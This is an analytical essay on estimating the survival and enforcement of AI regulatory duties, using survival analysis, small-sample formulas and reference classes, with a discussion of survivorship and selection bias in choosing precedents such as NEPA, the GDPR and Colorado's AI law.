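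Christoph Knill, a political scientist in Munich, and several colleagues have studied the total stock of rules instead of the fate of particular laws. Their main finding, which Knill calls policy accumulation, is that governments keep adding rules and seldom remove old ones (European Research Council, *When policies pile up*). *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap*, by Adam, Hurka and colleagues, finds growth even in social policy, where governments have been under pressure to cut for decades. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) reviews similar work that uses terms such as "rule growth" and "policy layering".

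Individual rules can be repealed even as the total number grows. If a country has 100 rules, adds ten in a year and repeals four of the original ones, its total grows by 6%, but each original rule faced a 4% risk of repeal. The accumulation of rules supports a forecast that there will be more AI rules in 2035 than today, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular assessment duty will be among them.

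### Survival analysis

Survival analysis lets these studies compare laws of different ages. It estimates the risk of failure in each year among the laws still in force at the start of that year. A law passed three years ago that is still in force contributes three years of evidence and then drops out of the calculation, without being counted as permanent. Counting the share of laws repealed so far would make young laws look safer than they are, because they have had less time to fail. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) uses survival analysis to study repeals and notes that epidemiologists use it to study how long patients live with an illness.

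If the yearly risk, h, stays constant, the share of laws that survive t years is:

share surviving = (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>

At a risk of 4.5% a year, the middle of Patashnik's range, 95.5% of programmes survive the first year and 95.5% of those survive the second. After ten years, 63% (0.955<sup>10</sup>) remain.

The same calculation can be done for eleven recent assessment duties, from Canada's 2019 directive to the Illinois safety law of 2026. By early December 2026, they had been on the books for a combined total of about 32 years. Two of them, Colorado's duty and Biden's reporting duty for developers, were rolled back in that time, a rate of about 6% a year. With so few rollbacks, the true risk could plausibly be from 1% to 20% a year.

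| Sample | What counts as failure | Yearly risk | Share surviving ten years at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal programmes in their first decade | Programme changed into something else or ended | 4–5% | about 63% |
| US executive orders, next presidential term | Formal revocation | about 3% | about 75% |
| State policies that narrowly passed a referendum | No version in force | about 0.2%, averaged over 100 years | about 98% |
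| Eleven recent assessment duties | Rolled back | about 6% | about 53% |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions of failure, but the table still gives a rough range for the chance that lawmakers formally end a new AI duty within a few years. A risk of 3% to 6% a year is a reasonable starting estimate, though the referendum figure shows that risks over a much longer period can be far lower.

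The constant risk is a simplifying assumption. According to Patashnik, programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. Freitas-Groff similarly found that the advantage of having passed a referendum shrank mainly in the early decades and then levelled off. A law with a risk of 4.5% a year for ten years and 1% a year after that would have a 52% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 25% if the risk stayed at 4.5%.

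The average yearly risk that a law is weakened or repealed can fall with age even if no individual law gets safer, because the fragile laws go first. Suppose half of all new laws have a 10% yearly risk and half have a 1% risk, and neither risk ever changes. The average starts at 5.5%, but drops to about 3.5% among laws that survive ten years and 2.2% among those that survive twenty. NEPA was 53 years old when Congress made its first major cut to it, which fits the view that its earlier opponents happened to be weak better than the view that age had made it safe.

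The risk of repeal rises and falls sharply with political control. Ragusa and Birkhead found that major repeals cluster when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did after the 1994 elections. Suppose a duty faces a 2% risk of repeal in nine years out of ten and a 12% risk in the year after its opponents take power. Its chance of lasting the decade is 73%, almost the same as with a steady 3% risk. But a forecaster who used 3% for the year after the change in power would underestimate the risk by a factor of four. Unless forecasters adjust for elections, average rates work better for ten-year forecasts than for one-year forecasts.

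### How little a few cases establish

Most arguments about AI regulation rest on a handful of cases, but a simple formula can estimate the chance of an outcome from so few. If nothing is known beforehand and k out of n similar cases had the outcome, the estimated chance that the next case will have it is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps a forecaster from concluding that something is impossible because it has not happened in three tries.

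Of the six AI duties compared with NEPA, TSCA and the GDPR, only Colorado's ended in a rollback. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of rollback at (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%, with a 90% interval from about 5% to 52%. The six cases are therefore consistent with rollback being rare or as likely as not. Ten rollbacks in sixty cases would narrow the interval to about 10% to 26%.

Even that range is valid only if the cases are independent. Two of the six are parts of the EU's AI Act and depend on the same Commission, so the six carry less information than six independent cases would. However, a forecaster usually has some prior evidence. Suppose larger samples suggest a 20% chance of rollback over the period in question, and the forecaster gives them as much weight as ten cases. Adding two rollbacks in ten to the one in six gives three in sixteen, or 19%. The right weight is a matter of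 judgement, because it depends on how closely federal programmes or executive orders resemble an AI law.

### Bills and deadlines

Most bills fail before there is a law to repeal. About 2% of the bills introduced in a recent Congress became law, according to GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation. The true success rate is somewhat higher because leaders often fold small bills into large ones.

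State legislatures pass more. The Future of Privacy Forum, the non-profit that ran the working group of state legislators on AI, tracked 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. About 20, just under 10%, had passed. The list includes narrow bills on chatbots and health care as well as broad ones, so the rate is probably lower for bills that would require assessments from thousands of companies. Only one of thirteen legislatures, those of Colorado and the twelve states Ball listed, enacted such a requirement by statute.

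Many duties can't take effect until an agency writes rules, and agencies usually write them late. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the EPA had met only 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. By July 2013, regulators had missed 172 (62%) of the 279 rulemaking deadlines that had passed under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The EPA finished on time only one of its first thirty chemical evaluations under the 2016 reform.

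A missed rulemaking deadline delays a duty only if the duty depends on the rule, as the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems depended on technical standards. A duty of that kind is more likely than not to start late.

### A worked forecast

Consider a hypothetical bill introduced in a large American state in January 2027. It would require the developers of large AI models, and the companies that use those models to choose job applicants, to assess the risk of discrimination from July 2028. A company will face a working duty only if three things happen: the state enacts the bill, the duty starts on time, and someone outside the company then enforces it. The chance of all three is:

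P(enacted) × P(starts on time, if enacted) × P(enforced, if started)

The forecast will count the same obstacle twice unless the second and third figures each come from cases that had already passed the previous stage.

The bill fits at least three reference classes. The widest is AI rules in general, where 10% of state bills passed and three of six duties started on time. This class also includes five older duties, of which NEPA, REACH and the GDPR had some outside enforcement in their first years, while TSCA and New York City's audits had very little. A narrower class covers laws on high-risk uses of AI. Only one of thirteen states passed such a law, none of three (Colorado's, the EU's and New York City's) started on time, and the only one in force was barely enforced. The third class covers duties on developers of the largest models. Governors signed three of the four state bills that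 reached them, SB 53 and two other duties started on time, and the EU's AI Office used its powers promptly, if its requests for information count as enforcement.

The small-sample formula turns these records into the following forecasts:

| Reference class | Enacted | Starts on time | Enforced | All three | Last two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules in general | 10% | 50% | 57% | 3% | 29% |
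| High-risk uses | 13% | 20% | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| Largest developers | 67% | 80% | 67% | 36% | 53% |

Every row uses real cases and the same method, but the forecasts for the whole chain run from 1% to 36% because of the reference-class problem. Most of the gap comes from the 67% passage rate, which covers only bills that had already reached a governor, while the hypothetical bill has just been introduced. Replacing it with the general passage rate of 10% cuts the third forecast from 36% to about 5%, and the range becomes 1% to 5%. That is narrow enough for a company to decide against building a compliance department just because a bill has been introduced.

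If the state enacts the bill, only the last column matters, and the range is 7% to 53%. At that point, the text of the law is a much better guide than precedents. A light duty on a few developers would be near the top of the range, and a broad one on every employer near the bottom. The stages are also linked, because the concessions that get a bill passed make it easier for the law to start on time and may leave less to enforce.

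Repeal has a smaller effect than any of these stages. Three years at a 5% yearly risk of repeal would multiply each forecast by 0.86, lowering 29% to 25%. A duty that misses its start date can still start later, so it is more likely to be working by, say, 2032 than to start on schedule.

### Laws weakened without repeal

The largest gap in these datasets is that most record only formal changes to a law's text, so they miss laws that lie dormant, as TSCA did until 2016. Gravey and Jordan left out enforcement because changes in it are hard to interpret without knowing how each country applies the law. Their method would therefore have missed a directive whose text stayed the same while inspections stopped.

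Officials can also weaken a law through the detailed decisions they make after it passes. *Many faces of dismantling* (Pollex and Lenschow, 2019) argues that this happens in EU environmental policy, where non-legislative acts can change a policy's effect after lawmakers adopt it. Two of the coming decisions on European assessment duties are of this kind: the lists of activities exempt from the GDPR's assessments, and the Commission's rules on overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law.

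A statute can also lose major parts without being repealed. Scheffler (2024) calls the lost parts of the Affordable Care Act its "ghosts". Congress or the courts removed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they had taken effect, and in some cases hardly anyone noticed. A dataset of landmark repeals would still count the Act as in force. Scheffler traces some of the losses to trade-offs between getting the law enacted and making it last, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that concessions make a law durable.

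The same problem can arise when governments adopt rules faster than they hire people to apply them, which Knill and his colleagues call "empty" rule growth. New York City's unfunded law on AI hiring tools is a small example.

Repeal data can also overstate deregulation. In 1986, President Reagan signed a single order that revoked more than 360 earlier ones, but this changed almost nothing because most of them had long since served their purpose.

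Of the nine assessment duties that either reached the age of five or ended sooner, lawmakers or a president had rolled back two by that age. Another two, TSCA's controls on existing chemicals and New York City's audits, were still in force but had little effect. A count of repeals alone would have missed these two of the four failures. Nine cases are too few to establish the ratio, but they suggest that a forecaster who takes a 5% yearly risk from the repeal studies should add a separate and possibly equal risk that the duty stays in force but stops having much effect.

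## How the choice of precedents distorts the forecast

Counts of repeals miss dormant laws, and forecasts based on well-known precedents tend to leave out laws that disappeared, because few people remember a duty that ended after three years. Judging all cases by the ones that lasted is survivorship bias, which can double an estimate even when every fact used to make the estimate is true.

Suppose legislatures enacted 100 assessment duties. Fifty lapsed unnoticed. The other 50 survived, and 35 of those tightened. An observer who studies the duties still in force sees that 35 out of 50, or 70%, tightened. But the true rate for newly enacted duties is 35 out of 100, or 35%. A simple formula connects the two figures:

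rate among all duties = rate among survivors × share that survived

Correcting the 70% figure requires a survival rate from another source. If duties had a 5% yearly risk of repeal, about 60% would last ten years, and the 70% would fall to 42%.

The EU's 1995 data protection directive required organisations to notify national authorities about their data processing, a now-forgotten duty that the GDPR replaced. A forecast that starts from the GDPR leaves this duty out.

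### Famous laws and convenient laws

A surviving law can also escape notice because nothing dramatic happened to it. People cite NEPA because the environmental statements it requires grew much longer. If they had stayed short, few people outside environmental law would have heard of NEPA, and Tabarrok would not have used it as an example. Canada's directive on automated decisions is much closer to an AI law, but it has produced no famous court case and no 600-page documents.

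Relying on famous precedents can also make regulation look weaker than it is. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control but mostly forget the technologies that governments abandoned. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas has since listed about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint. The list is evidence that restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead.

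Advocates also bias the choice of precedents. Critics of AI rules often choose nuclear power, as Tabarrok did, or drug approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing AI models, starts with the heart drug propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay's other examples, experimental AIDS treatments and early Covid tests, were also delayed.

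Supporters of AI rules also cite the FDA as a precedent. In a debate with Dean Ball that Shapira published, the physicist Max Tegmark mentioned an "FDA for AI" as the kind of ordinary safety standard other industries already meet. The two sides disagree about whether drug approval did more good than harm, but either way it has lasted, and the FDA still decides which new drugs may go on sale.

Supporters also favour aviation as a precedent. Murdick and Vogel (2025) took flight recorders as their model in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants technical testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*.

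In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. He cites several arms treaties and the ban on CFCs, which tlevin also cited against Tabarrok, to show that governments have done similar things before, but warns that this doesn't make a treaty easy. Citing selected successes is sound here because one success is enough to prove that something is possible, but estimating how likely it is would also require looking at the failures.

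Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, choose tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as precedents. They write that in each case industry interests spread doubt about the science and delayed regulation until long after it was needed. All four dangers were real, so a test of whether governments should wait for more evidence would also need some alarms that proved false.

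### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists call the general mistake "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because of the result one wants to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested a well-known example. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments kept workers' organisations weak, and concluded that this helped growth.

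Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, they accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Researchers had overlooked the slow-growing countries, which had repressed their workers just as often.

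Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept the warning but doubt this test. They argue that labour unrest in Chile and Argentina contributed to crises that brought both repression and slow growth, so counting these countries as evidence against the theory is misleading. They expect the link between repression and growth to reappear among the more advanced economies once such cases are reinterpreted and some missing countries are added. A wider sample therefore helps only if the same causes operate throughout it.

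Selecting cases by outcome can also hide a real cause. In an invented example, Collier and Mahoney keep only the cases with high outcomes, and the estimated effect of the true cause drops from 0.77 to 0.18. A researcher who studied only assessment duties that grew would have a similar problem. If nearly all of them allowed outsiders to sue, the researcher would have few duties without lawsuits to compare them with, and lawsuits would seem to explain little. The researcher might also notice that the growing duties were vaguely worded and conclude that vagueness causes growth. But TSCA's "unreasonable risk" was vague too, and that law went nearly unused for decades.

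Collier and Mahoney also argue that studying a case in more depth does not remove the bias. A more detailed history of NEPA would explain NEPA better, but it would still cover only a case in which the duty grew.

### Research on laws that spread

People who expect AI laws to spread from state to state can draw on nearly 800 articles about how policies spread between governments. Most of these articles study policies that spread widely. In one review of the research, the 23 policies covered had spread to an average of just over 29 American states each.

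Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured how much the choice of precedents matters. They studied interstate compacts, formal agreements that a state joins by adopting a shared text, because they could list every compact open to all the states. Of the 43 compacts, eight had at least 41 members, but 20 had ten or fewer, including five that had only one member and so had never taken effect.

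They then estimated what made a state more likely to join, first using only the 19 compacts with at least 20 members, as a conventional study would, and then using all 43.

| Influence on joining | Result from the 19 popular compacts, compared with all 43 |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring states had joined | Effect more than twice as large |
| Complexity of the compact | Effect more than four times as large |
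| Number of states that had already joined | Effect only about half as large |
| Help from professional associations | No visible effect, though all 43 showed a positive one |

Karch and colleagues acknowledge that compacts differ from ordinary laws, so these ratios may not carry over to AI bills. Their study still shows that leaving out the failures can change which causes seem to matter. A forecaster who learned only from the 19 states with privacy laws might watch Colorado's neighbours and overlook the working group of legislators that Ball described. Ball noticed that group but still expected too much, because a network's help can improve a bill's chances and still leave it unlikely to pass.

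### Forty-three lessons from nuclear history

AI researchers choose among nuclear precedents in a similar way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched citation databases, a preprint archive and the web for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found 43 and sorted them by the problem they address:

| Problem | Typical nuclear precedent | Typical lesson |
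|---|---|---|
| Controlling a technology early on | Physicists' attempts at secrecy before 1945, and the Baruch Plan for international control | Mostly warnings, since both largely failed |
| Rivalry between great powers | Cold War deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Deter rivals, or control key inputs such as chips |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Borrow some functions, but don't copy the whole agency |
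| Safety rules within a country | Regulators of nuclear power plants | Fairly optimistic: adapt methods that already work |

The forecast depends on which part of nuclear history a researcher picks. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which suggests that rival powers won't accept joint control, while the later Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that they sometimes will. Some researchers treat the regulation of nuclear power as a model, although Tabarrok cites it as a failure. Hatz finds that early works mostly examined the 1940s, while recent ones more often examine later treaties and regulators. She suggests that AI is developing so fast that the most relevant precedent may change before researchers finish studying it.

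Hatz's review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. Someone who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful in it probably wouldn't have written such a work, so the 43 works can't show how often the comparison fails.

Hatz's defense of the analogy doesn't require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. Hatz argues that nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't yield a probability. As a basis for estimating one, nuclear history is still a single case, a limitation that several of the reviewed works acknowledge.

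### Counting during a retreat

People who answer the NEPA argument with a list of recent repeals risk the opposite error. Colorado's repeal, the EU's delay and the revocation of Biden's order all happened within about eighteen months of each other, while governments were cutting many kinds of regulation.

The choice of precedents can change a base rate substantially. The eleven recent assessment duties had accumulated about half of their combined time on the books by the end of 2024, but both rollbacks came after that date, so a count ending then would have found none.

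| Period counted | Years on the books | Rollbacks | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | about 16 | 0 | 0% |
| January 2025 to December 2026 | about 16 | 2 | about 13% |
| Whole period | about 32 | 2 | about 6% |

At a loss rate of 13% a year, only a quarter of duties would last ten years, about half as many as at 6%. Even 6% may be too high for a calmer decade, because so much of the record comes from two hostile years.

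Geddes describes the related trap of explaining a trend by its latest and most striking values. Her example is the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, which went to press after two years of unusually low inflation. Inflation soon rose again. Collier and Mahoney reply that Hirschman had allowed for that possibility, and that recent years can mislead in either direction.

American AI policy has already shown signs of changing direction. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner complained in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* that the Trump administration seemed to be abandoning its light-touch approach a couple of months after proposing it. A forecaster who assumes that the approach of 2025 will last may be as mistaken as one who in 2020 expected NEPA to keep growing.

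### Ten cases with the information of three or four

Similar laws in several states are weaker evidence for a forecast than the same number of independent decisions, because states influence each other. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, explains that states copy policies that met their goals elsewhere, and also policies that seem likely to help legislators win re-election. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization Across U.S. States* reports that over the past two decades, states under similar party control have tended to adopt the same policies, even after allowing for their voters' views.

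Shared pressure can link laws that have no common text. Ten setbacks from 2025 and 2026 fall roughly into three groups:

| Main source of pressure | Setbacks |
|---|---|
| Trump administration | Revocation of Biden's order, cuts to the agencies' AI memorandum, withdrawal of NEPA's rules, weaker defence of the solvent ban, legal attack on Colorado's law |
| European Commission | Delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties, proposed changes to the GDPR, end of the REACH revision |
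| State governors | Veto in Virginia, cuts to New York's RAISE Act |

The grouping is imperfect. Colorado's governor had wanted changes before Trump took office, for example, and judges made their own decision about the solvent ban. But these ten events are not ten separate tests of whether assessment duties last.

Statisticians use a formula for the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

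effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, and ρ is the average correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Nobody has measured ρ for AI laws. If it is 0.2, ten cases provide as much evidence as 3.6 independent ones, and if it is 0.25, they provide as much as 3.1.

Suppose five of ten duties had failed. If the cases were independent and nothing else was known, a 90% interval for the failure rate would be about 27% to 73%. If the ten cases provide only as much information as four independent ones, the interval widens to between 19% and 81%. Collecting more examples of the same kind hardly helps. If the correlation between cases (ρ) is 0.2, sixty cases provide as much information as 4.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above five. A law from another decade or political system adds more information than another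 American state bill from 2025.

AI has influenced some of the precedents themselves. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) examines efforts to weaken nuclear safety rules so that companies can build power plants for AI faster. According to Just Security, Trump's executive orders move much of the licensing authority from an independent regulator to the Energy Department, which risks combining the promotion and regulation of nuclear power again. Demand from data centres also helped build support for the 2026 cuts to NEPA. A forecaster who cites weaker nuclear or environmental rules as separate evidence that AI rules will weaken may be counting the effect of the AI boom twice.

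### Remedies

The first remedy is to write down a rule for choosing cases before looking at how they turned out. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars commonly admit to picking cases for practical reasons and constructing the comparison afterwards. Some rules are also far more reliable than others, as Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found in computer simulations.

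Ball's list of twelve states meets this test because he published it before most of the bills had succeeded or failed. The list of fourteen duties, from NEPA to the New York and Illinois safety laws, does not. NEPA, TSCA and the GDPR are on that list because people already cite them, and Colorado's law attracts attention partly because of its repeal.

A second remedy is to list every duty enacted in a given period, as Karch and colleagues did with compacts. Geddes recommends a random sample when the full list is too long. Collier and Mahoney warn that random samples can cause more problems than they prevent when there are few cases, and suggest choosing cases whose outcomes vary as much as those on the full list. The fourteen duties include some that lapsed, stalled or had little effect, so they avoid the most obvious form of survivorship bias. But they are not a complete list, and nobody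 knows whether they include the same proportion of failures as a complete list would.

Omitting the privacy laws of states other than California makes assessment duties look more fragile than they are. Sixteen of these states passed general privacy laws with assessment duties between 2021 and 2024, and by December 2026 those duties had been law for a combined 55 years or so. If none of them has lapsed, adding them to the eleven recent duties cuts the yearly rate of rollback from 6% to just over 2%. Most of these states worked from the same template, however, so their laws count as far fewer than sixteen independent cases.

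The evidence best supports using several reference classes. For the hypothetical 2027 state bill, three classes gave chances ranging from 1% to 36% that the bill would lead to a working duty. That range is useful only if the forecaster reports all of it or sets the weight of each class in advance. Otherwise, an advocate can calculate all three figures and publish only the one that best suits their case.

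Finally, forecasters should record a probability and a date before the outcome is known. The explanations for why the fourteen duties succeeded or failed don't meet this standard, because they came afterwards, when it was easy to find a cause that fitted. Anyone with a theory about precedents can still record a forecast for Colorado's replacement law, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027, and for the EU's postponed duties for stand-alone systems, which are due to apply from 2 December 2027.
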